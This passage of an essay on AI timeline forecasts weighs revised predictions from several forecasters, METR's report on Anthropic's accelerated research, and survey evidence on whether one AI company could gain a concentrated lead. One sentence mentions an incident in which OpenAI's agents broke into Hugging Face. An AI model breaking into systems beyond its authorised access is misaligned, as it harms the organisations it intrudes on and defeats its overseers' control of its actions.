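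Most of these examples involve governments. Chan and colleagues include companies among the bodies that check one another, but they don't describe how one company would outrun the rest. They come closest when they warn that a badly designed regulation could let a government slow research at every company except its favourite. They also say that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that advances in areas that favour defenders could make the world more stable.

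### Forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025 its new model predicted full automation of coding years later than its earlier model had. In April 2026 the group reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had thought that replacing a company's programmers would require an AI with 80 percent reliability on tasks that take a person three years. After Claude Opus 4.6 he cut the requirement to tasks that take one year.

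If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, cutting the required length to a third brings the forecast date forward by only about six months. The group also revised its dates twice within five months, in opposite directions, which suggests that the dates are quite sensitive to whichever model came out last.

Greenblatt's estimates turned out too low, at least on METR's numbers. In spring 2026, when Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive, he put the true figure at about 1.6, according to Todd. The AI Futures Project told Todd its estimate was similar. Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year, but METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9.

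Greenblatt's estimate was further off in terms of labour. If software supplied half of earlier progress, his formula turns his range into a labour uplift of about 1.6 to 2.4. METR's result implies an uplift of nearly 4, even after excluding the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes. In hindsight, he discounted the staff's figure of 4 too heavily. But by autumn the staff were reporting 12, so some discount still seems right. METR also said it would not be surprised by a true pace of 1.3, the top of his range for pace.

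Todd had named a test in advance. He reasoned from Anthropic's own index that Claude Mythos should manage tasks of about six hours with 80 percent reliability, which would be six months of progress in two months, and called this a key thing to watch. METR's figure was about half that. Anyone relying on this test would have concluded in May that nothing unusual was happening, six months before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The two measurements use different tasks, and the later one includes models Anthropic had not released, so no single benchmark is a safe guide here.

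In 2020 Cotra put the median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution at about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it up to about 2040. In November 2026 she called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, ranking it well above the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. She wrote that a naive reading of the report implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected.

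Others barely changed their views. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that he had made only minor updates, because the companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. He thought anyone who had to make a major update had been making a mistake before. His argument is reasonable, although the companies' claims about their own acceleration were weaker evidence than an outside group's eleven weeks of work with the data.

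### Who asked about concentration

All of these revisions concern speed. A forecaster could move the date of superintelligence from 2040 to 2028 and still expect five companies to reach it within months of one another. The surveys and panels came closest to asking about concentration with these questions:

| Who asked | Question about speed | Nearest question to concentration |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Is an argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | How worrying is AI that boosts authoritarian control? |
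| Field and colleagues | Do you expect an intelligence explosion? | Will companies release AI that speeds up research, or keep it? |
| METR | Will AI progress triple its pace before 2029? | None among the reported results |
| Forecasting Research Institute | When will AGI arrive? | How much will AI companies be worth per employee? |

More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought that AI boosting authoritarian control deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. This is weak evidence about whether one developer will lead, because a government could use AI that any of several companies sells.

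The interviews bear more directly on a local takeoff, because a company that keeps its best model to itself is harder to catch. Twelve of the 25 people interviewed said companies would want to deny rivals a useful tool, and ten said chips would be worth more in research than in serving customers. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Against this, ten said companies need revenue to keep raising money. Seven expected governments to step in, and one of them thought the FBI would raid a company that hid such a system.

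Six participants raised the concentration of power, although none of the 14 main questions asked about it directly. One, who had left a frontier company, feared that the first to automate research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. Three others doubted that anyone could keep such a lead, because of staff moves, spying and independent discovery. Field and colleagues' abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but more participants worried that automated research would amplify other risks (18) or that society would not adapt in time (17).

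There is no baseline for measuring how opinion about concentration has changed. This would be easy to fix, since METR and the Forecasting Research Institute already ask about a threefold acceleration. They could also ask how many months behind the second company would be if it happened.

### How much weight each group deserves

Company staff know the most, since only they have used the unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain from reporting a large speed-up. This is especially true at Anthropic, whose planned share offering could be the largest ever, according to KSL. Company leaders don't always claim a large speed-up, though. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, ETV Bharat reports.

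The large panels have less at stake and include people who would never write about AI timelines unless asked. They also have less direct contact with the evidence, and most of their recent errors have been in the same direction.

Independent forecasters publish their numbers and reasoning, so readers can see that Greenblatt's range was too low. But they choose to work on the subject because they think it matters, and they talk to one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her November post, and Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project had reached similar low estimates in the spring. If five of these forecasters agree, it is safer to count that as one or two independent opinions.

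Company staff lose much of their advantage when forecasting whether AI capabilities will be concentrated in one company. An Anthropic researcher knows how good Anthropic's unreleased models are, but can only guess at OpenAI's.
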